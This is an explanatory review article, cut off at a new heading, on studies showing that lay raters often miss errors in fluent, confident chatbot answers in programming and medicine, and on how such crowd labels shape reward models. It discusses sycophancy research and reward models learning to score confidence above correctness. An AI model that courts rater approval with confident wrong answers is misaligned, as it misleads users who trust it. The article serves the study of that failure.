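# Lay preference for fluent, confident but wrong answers, and what it implies for reward models trained on crowd labels

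## What lay preference, expert judgment and a reward model are

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human opinion. People compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which ones they choose. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce more answers like the chosen ones. Some of these people have no training in the subject of the question. They cannot always check whether an answer is right, but they can nearly always tell whether it is well written and sounds confident. Researchers have asked how often this leads people to approve of wrong answers, and how much of that approval carries over to the reward model.

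*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) reproduces two answers to a C++ beginner's question, one from ChatGPT and one from a person on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The beginner had written a program that stores numbers in a list with ten places. The user types a position and a value. If the position is outside the list, the program should print a message and stop, but it crashed.

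The bug is an "or" that should be an "and". Before it stores a value, the program tests whether the position is at least 0 *or* below 10. Every number passes that test, including 12, so the program writes outside its list. The human answer corrects this line. ChatGPT's answer opens with "The problem with your code is" but identifies a different line, the one that decides when to stop. It changes "or" to "and" there, so that the program stops only if the position is both below 0 and at least 10, which is impossible. With this change, the program would still write outside its list, and it would no longer stop on a bad position. The answer presents this mistake with a fluent explanation and a block of replacement code.

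Suppose the writer of the blunt human reply had been less sure and had begun with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) adds this hedge to answers to test reward models. The comparison would then be between a hedged, correct answer and a polished, wrong one.

A lay rater, here someone who cannot read C++, can see that both replies are about the crash, that one is tidy and gives a confident diagnosis, and that the other starts with a doubt. The lay rater has little else to judge by. An expert rater, someone with recognised training in the field of the question, can ignore the tone and test position 12 on each repaired program to see which one still fails. A lay–expert gap is any difference between the two raters' judgments of the same answers. There may be no gap, since the lay rater may guess well or notice that ChatGPT's reply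 ends with the statement that the new condition can never be true.

### Three findings that need different data

The claim that people "fall for" polished wrong answers can mean several things, and researchers need different data to establish each.

Lay preference for wrong answers can mean that raters miss the error and accept the answer as correct. To count missed errors, a researcher needs wrong answers, a reliable verdict on each, and the rater's own verdict. Raters can judge each answer alone, without a second one for comparison. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark yes or no for each type of error on a list, including factual error, and then marked a subset of 300 examples themselves for comparison. A separate group gave the outputs an overall score from 1 to 5, so the people scoring had not just gone through a checklist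 of errors.

Lay preference for wrong answers can also mean that raters score right and wrong answers alike. Testing this requires ratings of both kinds of answer, but raters never have to compare them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), each participant saw ten questions with one answer each, drawn at random from a pool of ninety. The pool held thirty answers from doctors, thirty AI answers that physicians had judged accurate, and thirty AI answers of "low accuracy". Participants rated the answers one at a time on five-point scales. Researchers can use this design to compare average ratings between groups of answers, but it cannot show that anyone prefers a wrong answer to a right one, because participants never chose between the two.

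Similar averages also have several possible explanations. Participants may have missed the errors, or noticed them and given credit for clarity anyway, or the study may have been too small to detect a real difference. The low-accuracy group also includes doubtful answers as well as plainly wrong ones, because four physicians judged each AI answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" for accuracy, and three maybes were enough to put an answer in that group.

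Finally, it can mean that raters choose a wrong answer when a right one is available. Only this is strictly a preference for wrong answers. To detect it, researchers must have raters choose between two answers to the same question, shown side by side, and must know independently which is correct. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used a set of 266 common misconceptions built for this purpose. In each pair of replies, one corrected the misconception and explained why, and the other argued convincingly for it. Five crowdworkers chose between them without access to the internet. The researchers counted both the average person's choice and the majority of the five, which is useful because a wrong answer that attracts one rater in five is a much smaller problem than one that wins the vote.

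None of these findings implies the others. A rater can miss the mistake in ChatGPT's C++ answer and still pick the human one because it is shorter, or spot the mistake and pick ChatGPT's answer anyway because it explains more. Kabir and colleagues are unusual in having collected all three kinds of data in one sitting. Their 12 programmers rated the correctness and quality of each answer and then said which of the two they preferred. ChatGPT was right on three of the eight questions, so the choices have to be split by question to find the share that went to wrong answers.

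### Who is lay, and what the rater sees

Whether someone is a lay rater depends on the question. A professional JavaScript developer who has never used C++ is a lay rater for the crashing program. Kabir and colleagues therefore asked participants how familiar they were with the topic of each question, reasoning that familiarity depends more on what a programmer has used lately than on years of experience. In one part of *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of how people and models judge long research answers, computer scientists sorted the questions into those within, near and outside their own expertise. The middle category is useful because many raters know enough to follow an answer but too little to catch its errors.

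The meaning of "expert" also varies. The physicians who judged the medical answers were experts in the ordinary sense. Hosking and colleagues put the word in quotation marks because they checked the crowdworkers' work themselves. The three researchers could take more care than a crowdworker, but they had no special training in most of what they checked.

How much expertise a rater needs depends on what the rating is for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates annotators who supply evidence about a fact, and who therefore need some credentials, from annotators who supply evidence about what a community thinks, for whom membership of a representative sample is enough. Crowd labels, the ratings or choices of many people whom nobody selected for expertise in the field, suit the second job much better. A crowd's vote on the C++ pair is decent evidence about which answer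 is more pleasant to read. It is poor evidence about which one stops the crash. (Whether an expert's verdict always settles the matter is a separate question.)

The features that might sway a rater are separate too, although they tend to arrive together.

*Fluency* is how correct and easy to follow the language is. Hosking and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean the absence of grammar and spelling mistakes.

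*Confidence* is how sure the wording of an answer sounds, not how likely the answer is to be right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a study of how people respond to such wording, lists phrases from "I'm not sure, maybe it's" to "I'm completely sure it's", any of which can come before a true or false answer.

*Length* is the number of words in an answer. *Completeness* is how fully the answer covers the question. Kabir and colleagues count an answer as comprehensive if it addresses every part of the question and gives a full solution. A long answer can still be badly incomplete. When one user asked about the differences between three access modifiers in Java, the keywords that control which parts of a program can use a piece of code, ChatGPT defined neighbouring concepts at great length and left out the differences. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a paper on correcting reward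 models, points out that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information, so a rater who favours longer answers may have good reason to.

Human answers and correct answers can also sound confident. In the material that Shekar and colleagues used, one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor's reply began with a flat "No" and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. The AI replied that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. If the doctor was right, the AI's hedged answer was the worse of the two.

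Preferring confident wording is reasonable when the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues set out how a judge who is competent at the task should rank four versions of an answer, from best to worst: direct and correct, hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, direct and wrong. Someone who prefers ChatGPT's direct but wrong C++ answer to the hedged correct one ranks the worst version above the second best.

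Their template changes the hedge but not the answer. Asking a model to rewrite its whole reply in another tone gives a less clean comparison. When Hosking and colleagues told one model to be cautious and uncertain about making sloe gin, it disclaimed any knowledge of sloe gin and described ordinary gin. When told to be assertive, it gave a recipe for sloe gin. A rater may prefer the second reply for its tone or because it answers the question.

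### From crowd labels to a reward

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that evaluation metrics do the same. The main difference is that developers use a metric to see how good a model is and a reward model's score to change the model. A reward model also has to cover far more kinds of tasks than a typical metric. Researchers trained reward models on human feedback for game playing and robotics in 2017 and began applying the method to language models in 2019.

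For each training example, a person reads a question and two answers and picks the one they prefer. The record keeps the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the person's reasons. Some interfaces also let people say how strongly they prefer their choice, but developers still commonly reduce this to a plain win or loss before training, according to Lambert (2025) in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert also stresses that "chosen" does not mean "correct", because both answers may be wrong and the label records only that someone found one of them better. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

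To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probability unchanged, so a score has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the reward model as a proxy built from comparisons and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

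The reward model itself is normally a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number. For each labelled pair, training penalises it by −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is reversed. Suppose that a share q of raters choose A over B, and write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The average penalty is then

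−q · log sigmoid(d) − (1 − q) · log(1 − sigmoid(d)),

which is lowest where sigmoid(d) = q, that is, at d = log(q / (1 − q)). Training pushes the predicted win rate towards the observed one.

Take the C++ pair, and imagine that 60 lay raters out of 100 choose the polished wrong answer. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. A reward model that matches these raters exactly will score the wrong answer 0.41 above the right one. Had they split 50–50, the gap would be zero, and the score would give the chatbot no reason to favour either answer. (The 60 is invented for the arithmetic.)

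A reward model is trained on many different pairs of answers, often with only one or a few labels each, and has to learn which features of the text predict raters' choices across all of them. Correctness is one such feature, to the extent that raters can detect it. A confident tone is another, and biases that raters share can affect the score along with their knowledge. The formula doesn't include who made a choice or why.

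In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving the chatbot away from its starting point. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a version in which the algorithm maximises the average reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot has moved. In the ideal result, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's score. Lowering τ lets the chatbot move further from its starting point and increases optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or selection favours high-scoring answers.

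Best-of-N applies the same score without retraining the chatbot. The chatbot writes N answers to a question, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. At N = 1 the reward model has no influence, and its influence grows with N, so researchers can easily increase it in steps. Sharma and colleagues raised N from 1 to 32 in one experiment and as far as 4,096 in another.

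Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot directly on the chosen and rejected answers, and Coyne argues that nearly all the questions about annotators in RLHF apply there too. When a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly. A test suite would have exposed the error in ChatGPT's C++ repair at once. AI models also supply many preference labels in place of people. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown.

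## Programmers rating chatbot answers to Stack Overflow questions

The C++ answer that changed the wrong "or" comes from the best-known study of programmers judging a chatbot, which Kabir and colleagues presented in 2024 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. They checked 517 ChatGPT answers for errors and, separately, had 12 people choose between ChatGPT's answers and human ones. The participants mostly preferred the human answers. Later authors sometimes conflate the two parts of the study. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025), a study of how models respond to insecure code, yet cites the work for the claim that "many developers prefer ChatGPT due to their well-articulated language".

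### Errors in 517 answers

Kabir and colleagues chose questions that varied in type, age and popularity. About a third were in the top 10% of Stack Overflow questions by views, and another third were in the bottom 10%. They gave each question to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and kept its first answer. Two of the researchers labelled the answers by comparing them with the accepted human answers and with documentation and tutorials. The labelling took about 216 hours. Before dividing up most of the answers, they both labelled the same 20 and reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

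The researchers found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. They counted an answer as incorrect if it misused even one term, but only 12% of the incorrect answers had terminology errors. Conceptual errors, where ChatGPT had misunderstood the question, were the most common and appeared in 54% of the incorrect answers. Factual errors appeared in 36% and faulty code in 28% (an answer could have several kinds of error). Of the code errors, 48% were in the logic, 39% were wrong uses of a library or function, sometimes one that did not exist, and only 2% were in the syntax. Programming tools flag syntax errors immediately, but code with faulty logic often runs without an error message, so a reader has to work out what the code does or test it with the right input to find the mistake.

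The researchers also judged 77% of ChatGPT's answers verbose, mostly because they repeated themselves or included unnecessary background. They averaged 266 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 214 for human answers. Still, 65% of ChatGPT's answers were complete.

The 52% error rate depends on the mix of questions. ChatGPT was wrong on 45% of the most viewed questions and 58% of the least viewed. It was wrong on 47% of questions posted before its release and 58% of those posted after. Kabir and colleagues tried GPT-4 on 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly.

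The researchers compared the tone of 2,000 ChatGPT answers with that of the human answers to the same questions, using a program that counts words in preset categories. ChatGPT scored 13% higher on "clout", a category for confident and influential language. It used 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps". It also used 4% fewer words of certainty, such as "always", but that difference was not statistically significant. Most of the confident tone therefore seems to come from leaving doubts out, although the researchers did notice phrases like "this will certainly fix it". People on Stack Overflow also warned more often about the risks and side effects of a solution. The researchers did not relate the word counts to the participants' choices, so the counts are not evidence that ChatGPT's style persuaded anyone.

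### What the 12 participants chose

The 12 participants were seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer. All had at least three years of programming experience, so they were lay raters only on topics they did not know. Kabir and colleagues drew eight questions at random from the 517, and ChatGPT had answered five of them wrongly. Participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the human answer in the same format and in random order. They had 20 minutes in total. They could not look for the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT, but they could skip unfamiliar topics, search the web and run code. The crowdworkers who judged misconceptions for Sharma and colleagues had no such help. All 12 programmers ran code from at least one answer.

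The programmers worked through about five questions each on average, which produced 56 rated pairs of answers. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time. On five-point scales, they also rated the human answers as more correct than the chatbot's (4.41 against 3.21), more useful (4.21 against 3.42) and more concise (4.16 against 3.69). The two did not differ significantly in completeness.

Participants correctly identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, so their existing opinions of ChatGPT may partly explain their preference for human answers.

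"Programmers often miss errors" is thus a fairer summary of the choices than "programmers prefer wrong answers". Participants failed to recognise a wrong answer 39% of the time, even with a search engine and a code editor available.

The most quoted evidence for the stronger claim is that 77% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were wrong. But ChatGPT was wrong on five questions in eight. If someone rated all eight pairs by tossing a coin, about 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers they chose would also be wrong, so only the gap of about 15 percentage points needs explaining.

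Chance could explain the share of wrong answers among those participants preferred. If people made 20 independent choices from a pool in which 62.5% of the answers were wrong, that share would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same few people and questions recur throughout the 56 pairs. Participants also skipped questions and ran out of time, so wrong answers may have made up more or less than 62.5% of what they rated. The published figures are safer left as percentages because they don't fit together exactly. ChatGPT's 34.82% share of the choices would be 19.5 of the 56 pairs.

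For a reward model, the important number is how often participants preferred a wrong ChatGPT answer to the human one. Multiplying the two published shares (35% and 77%) gives about 27% of all pairs. If ChatGPT was wrong in five-eighths of the pairs, participants chose its answer in about 43% of those pairs and the human answer in about 57%. By the formula from the previous section, a reward model that matched those choices would score the human answer about 0.28 higher. By the same arithmetic, participants chose ChatGPT's answer in only 21% of the pairs where it was right. It is hard to believe that they preferred ChatGPT twice as often when it was wrong, which is a good reason not to rely on the 43% either. An average over five questions can also hide one on which most participants chose the wrong answer, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not remove that shared error.

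Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between participants' familiarity with a topic and the errors they missed. Six of the 12 participants nonetheless blamed their own lack of expertise. The test used little data, and participants could skip the topics they knew least, so expertise may still help.

In interviews afterwards, seven participants said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and complete, readable solutions made them believe a wrong answer. Two mentioned how well it imitated human answers. The researchers observed that people often missed errors when checking an answer required running code or reading long documentation.

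When explaining their preferences, ten participants named correctness as a main factor and six named the style of the language. Of those six, four preferred ChatGPT's polite, structured prose and two preferred the casual tone of the human answers. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something."

### When nearly all the answers are right

Another study with a similar design had the opposite result. In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*, Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023; a different Kabir) gave 30 Java developers ten Stack Overflow questions each. Each question came with a ChatGPT answer and a human answer, both unlabelled. The developers preferred ChatGPT's answer in 203 of 300 comparisons. Two-thirds of the developers had only one or two years of Java experience.

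These developers had few wrong answers to prefer. The researchers reviewed all 130 questions in their collection and found no fundamentally wrong answer from either source. The 30 developers saw 32 of those questions, and for 30 of the 32, most of those who rated ChatGPT's answer called it correct. The human answers could also be hard to follow. When asked how to read and write the Windows registry in Java, ChatGPT gave two short examples, while the top human answer contained 386 lines of code with no explanation of how they worked. The researchers themselves preferred ChatGPT's answer to that question.

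The developers' preferences correlated strongly with which answer they found more readable (0.70) and more informative (0.73), but only weakly with whether they thought ChatGPT's answer was correct (0.26). A weak correlation with correctness is to be expected when nearly all the answers are correct. The correlations also do not show that readability caused the preference, since someone who already likes an answer may rate it as more readable.

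The developers marked "unsure" for the correctness of human answers 69 times and of ChatGPT's answers 40 times. Clear writing may have made them feel better able to judge. They also called ChatGPT's answers incorrect slightly more often (29 times against 25), so they were not uniformly more approving.

The two studies' results are compatible if programmers judge answers by correctness when they can see a difference and by readability when they cannot. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies used different questions.

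Li, Treude and Turel (2025) also found experimental evidence that presentation affects what programmers use. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, they had 173 programmers attempt a JavaScript problem and then gave them a ChatGPT solution with or without explanatory comments. Programmers submitted code closer to ChatGPT's when its solution had comments, whatever their expertise. All of ChatGPT's solutions passed the tests, so nobody was led into an error, and the comments may simply have helped people understand good code.

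### Programmers checking AI code for errors

Programmers can judge correctness well when they can test the code. For *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), 18 software developers compared pairs of programs, with three voting on each pair. The majority picked the correct program 84.9% of the time, and the developers' notes suggest that testing the code by hand was part of the reason. *CoSQA+* (2024), a benchmark for code search, reports that annotators who did not run tests still agreed with test-based labels on 89.1% of items.

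The developers' majority votes in the first of these studies scored only 59.7% on security. They had marked 73.9% of the pairs as equally secure, and each tie earned half a point. This implies that when they did pick one program as safer, they were right about 87% of the time. They rarely preferred the insecure program but usually failed to see the difference, so on security these professional programmers were close to lay raters. A reward model would learn almost nothing about security from labels like these. The developers were also more confident about security than about efficiency, even though they scored higher on efficiency (74.9%).

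Programmers did much worse with a subtler kind of code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition is true when a program runs and raises an error if it is not. Each participant saw up to ten functions, each with an AI-written assertion about its result, and judged whether the assertion was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way.

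One function takes two lists and returns the items they have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion keeps duplicates from the first list. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it. Adding more raters would not help here, because most of them make the same mistake.

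Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. Adding a comment made no significant difference to accuracy overall, though the researchers had expected written explanations to help. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required were worse than exact ones, and they made people more confident than no comment at all (4.25 against 3.99). Neither programming experience nor expertise in Python predicted accuracy. Kabir and colleagues found something similar about topic familiarity in a smaller group.

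Kaufman and colleagues measured how often participants missed errors, not whether they preferred incorrect assertions, since the study never had them choose between two assertions. Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and about half of the incorrect ones, so their approval, averaged over many examples, still gives some information about which assertions are right.

People without training in programming face a harder task, since they can only read an explanation of what the code did. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals the written methods and results of eight analyses by Meta's Llama 3.1. They warned participants on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to those who did best at finding them. Participants found some flaws, including technical ones, but no flaw was noticed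 by all ten. Five noticed that the AI tested only $1,000 when it was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200. In a second survey with new participants, eight out of nine noticed a similar flaw when the explanation was set out in clear steps. With samples this small, the difference only suggests that clear presentation can also expose a mistake.

### Current models and everyday use

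Some newer ways of collecting programmers' preferences make errors easier to see. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public site that runs the code from two anonymous models before the user votes. In one example, two photo gallery programs look equally reasonable as code, but only one produces a good gallery when it runs. The researchers used 4,731 votes to rank models but did not check the votes against tests of correctness.

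Other comparisons suggest that correctness influences preferences but is not the only influence. Across 31 models, *SWE-IF* (2025) finds that correctness and instruction following together predict human preference much better than either alone. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), 243 programmers worked with AI help, and their measured preferences tracked how helpful they found the AI but not necessarily how well they performed. Programmers also do not always like long explanations. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) finds that developers using a chat interface cared more than AI judges did about details specific to their problem and less about explanation and clarity, which matters when AI judges supply the labels instead of people.

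Programmers may also be more suspicious when they know an AI wrote the code. In a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% of code reviewers said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones, and experience did not predict who did. The survey did not measure how many errors reviewers catch.

The 52% error rate is out of date. On the coding tasks in *CodeAssay* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each passed 98.9%, compared with 77.3% for the older GPT-4o-mini. In working software, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds no link between changes written by AI agents and a higher risk of later bugs. Neither result is an error rate for Stack Overflow questions. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) uses such questions, but two AI models judged the answers. On questions about one set of software projects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its own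 answers an average score of 5.88, while GPT-4o gave the same answers 7.21. This gap is much larger than the difference between the two models' overall scores, so the AI judges' scores are a poor substitute for checking answers by hand.

Programmers who miss half of all wrong answers will accept far fewer of them if the model is rarely wrong. But the remaining errors could be harder to catch, and no study seems to have measured this with the models of late 2026. Kaufman and colleagues published in July 2026, but the assertions in their study came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No one appears to have repeated the original comparison with a current model either, by asking programmers to choose between its wrong answer and a correct human one.

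## Lay people and physicians rating medical answers

A gap between lay and expert ratings seems more likely in medicine than in programming, because a programmer can test an answer by running the code, while someone reading advice about a baby's cough must judge from the text. Researchers have found different kinds of gaps in medicine. Lay raters often prefer chatbot answers to doctors' answers, but in several studies physicians do too. In other studies, patients distrusted chatbot replies that physicians considered accurate.

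*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether lay raters notice inaccuracy. The earlier preprint gives the full statistics.

### Lay ratings of accurate and inaccurate AI answers

Shekar and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer patients, and had GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, answer them too. The questions were split equally among six areas, including symptoms, surgery and medication. Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, judged whether each AI answer was accurate. A "yes" earned three points, a "maybe" two and a "no" one, and an answer needed at least ten of the twelve possible points to count as high accuracy. By this standard, 56% of the answers had high accuracy. The other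 44%, classed as low accuracy, included debatable answers as well as wrong ones.

The researchers then ran three online experiments with about 100 people each. Participants saw a random mix of doctors' answers and high- and low-accuracy AI answers. In the first experiment, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time, no better than chance. They could therefore hardly have favoured or penalised answers for being written by AI, unlike the programmers in the Stack Overflow study, who usually recognised ChatGPT's answers.

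In the second experiment, 96 participants rated the answers without knowing the source.

| Average rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid (share of "yes") | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

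Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers as significantly more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. The low-accuracy AI answers also averaged slightly higher than the doctors' on these measures, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28 for validity and 0.16 for trust). Participants' willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between any of the three types of answer.

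Lay participants did not rate the high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than the low-accuracy ones (p = 0.12 for validity and 0.16 for trust). But the researchers had corrected these values for three comparisons, and the uncorrected value for validity would be about 0.06. A difference also appeared in the third experiment, where participants accepted 95–96% of the high-accuracy answers and 86–90% of the low-accuracy ones. Lay raters probably detected some of the difference in accuracy, but not much of it, since they still accepted nearly nine in ten of the answers that physicians had doubts about. The high- and low-accuracy answers were also for different questions, which may explain some of the difference in how participants judged them.

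Length does not explain why the AI answers did well. The doctors' answers averaged 47 words, the high-accuracy AI answers 44 and the low-accuracy ones 40, and these differences were not significant. Confidence is an unlikely explanation too, since physicians who did not know the source of each answer found no significant difference in how definite the doctors' and AI answers were.

The clearest difference is that participants understood the AI answers better than the doctors'. The AI answers did not score better on a standard readability formula, but it measures only the length of words and sentences, not how well they are written. Some of the doctors' replies were badly written. One, on how an American football player should tape his fingers, contains several misspellings and an unclosed bracket. Another repeats the patient's whole question before answering it. Fluency, in the narrow sense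 of correct language, may therefore explain part of the AI's advantage, although the experiment did not vary it.

In the third experiment, the researchers told participants that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. Trust in the high-accuracy AI answers averaged 4.55 with the doctor label and 4.10 with the AI label. For the low-accuracy answers, trust did not differ significantly between the doctor label (4.09) and the AI label (3.93).

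### Physicians who did not know the source

The four physicians who set the accuracy labels knew the answers came from AI. To test whether this affected their ratings, Shekar and colleagues had three of them also rate the doctors' answers, again knowing the source. Six other physicians from the same institutions rated both kinds of answer without knowing who had written them. Each answer received three ratings, for a total score between 3 and 9.

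Physicians who knew the source of the answers rated the doctors' answers 8.12 for accuracy on average and the AI answers 7.00. Physicians who did not know the source rated the doctors' answers 8.24 and the AI answers 8.11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The first three raters most likely scored the AI answers a point lower because they knew the source. Different people made the two sets of ratings, so the first three may have been stricter in general, but then they would have marked down the doctors too, and the doctors' scores were nearly the same in both sets.

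This weakens the accuracy labels. In this check, a total of 7 or more counted as high accuracy. The average AI answer scored exactly 7 from physicians who knew the source and well above 7 from those who did not. If the six had set the labels, the low-accuracy group would probably have been much smaller than 44%. Some answers in the lay experiments would have changed groups, and participants who called those answers valid would have been agreeing with physicians instead of missing errors.

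The labels are still worth something. If the physicians took about the same amount off every AI answer, the order of the answers would not change, and the low-accuracy group would still contain the ones they liked least. The comparison between the two groups of AI answers is therefore safer than any comparison between AI and doctors. Mislabelled answers would also make the two groups more alike, so lay raters may be somewhat better at telling them apart than the results suggest. (Which physicians were closer to the truth is a question about experts' own biases.)

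### When physicians prefer the chatbot too

If a chatbot's answers are better, people are right to prefer them. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) took 100 patients' questions from a German health website and compared GPT-4's answers with those of the website's panel of specialists. Sixty-four patients gave each answer one to five stars for empathy and for whether it would have helped them. Fifteen physicians, three per answer, rated the answers in their own specialties and also judged correctness and potential harm.

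Patients and physicians both favored ChatGPT's answers over the panel's. Patients rated them as more useful (4.04 against 2.98), and physicians rated them as more correct (4.51 against 3.55). Physicians also judged the panel's answers potentially harmful in 16.6% of their ratings, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT's.

Patients' and physicians' ratings diverged only when ChatGPT's answers were compared with each other. Sixteen of the 100 answers were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one physician. Physicians scored these lower than the rest for correctness (3.84 against 4.62) and usefulness (3.93 against 4.59), but patients did not. Most of the flagged answers recommended too much or too little treatment or diagnosis, or explained too little. Spotting these problems could take specialist knowledge, for example that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer.

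The data support a weaker conclusion than that of Armbruster and colleagues, who call it alarming that patients cannot recognise these dangers. For 15 of the 16 flagged answers, only one of the three specialists saw potential harm, so a patient who saw none would have agreed with the other two. On average, the physicians also rated the flagged answers close to "mostly correct". The patients judged whether an answer would have helped them, not whether it was correct or harmful, and a clear answer can help someone even if it leaves out a risk.

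*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) used a much larger sample and found that 1,454 lay people agreed with clinicians about which answers were better. The study reused 65 questions from a Reddit medical forum for which Ayers and colleagues had collected physicians' and ChatGPT's answers in 2023. Three clinicians in that earlier study had found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic. The lay participants agreed, and also gave ChatGPT's answers higher scores for quality and trust.

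Each participant read one answer, and the researchers varied who they said had written it. Trust averaged 3.94 for ChatGPT's text and 3.12 for physicians' text among participants who believed a physician had written the answer, and 3.58 and 2.76 among those who believed a chatbot had. The text therefore affected trust about twice as much as the label. Research assistants who did not know the source found the physicians' answers far more rushed and less structured. They also found them slightly more directive, which again suggests that a surer tone does not explain the higher trust in ChatGPT's answers. Neither the clinicians nor the lay participants checked the answers for factual errors, so their agreement does not establish that ChatGPT's answers were correct.

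In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) used 59 real messages that patients had sent through Stanford's health records system. Thirty people from a research registry rated their satisfaction with the clinicians' replies at 3.05 and with AI replies at 3.96. The AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and the clinicians' 254, so the comparison was partly between long and short replies. Participants were more satisfied with longer replies from clinicians, but not significantly more satisfied with longer AI replies. They may have disliked very short replies more than they liked long ones.

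Kim and colleagues also conclude that lay satisfaction did not always match clinicians' ratings of quality. They point out that lay raters were most satisfied with AI replies in cardiology, while six clinicians rated information quality highest in endocrinology. But satisfaction averaged 4.09 in cardiology and 4.00 in endocrinology, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.19, so the two are indistinguishable. The researchers also picked the AI version that clinicians rated best, which left few poor AI replies that could mislead lay raters.

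Reviews of this literature report similar results for tone and much less about accuracy. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies and found that raters considered AI replies about one standard deviation more empathetic. Results for patient satisfaction were mixed, and they found no randomised trials. They excluded 18 papers at the last stage for measuring something other than communication, such as diagnostic accuracy. Researchers who study whether people like an answer often don't check whether it is right. But *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026), a review of how researchers test health chatbots, cites a case in which higher ratings for empathy went with less agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

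### When patients trust the doctor more

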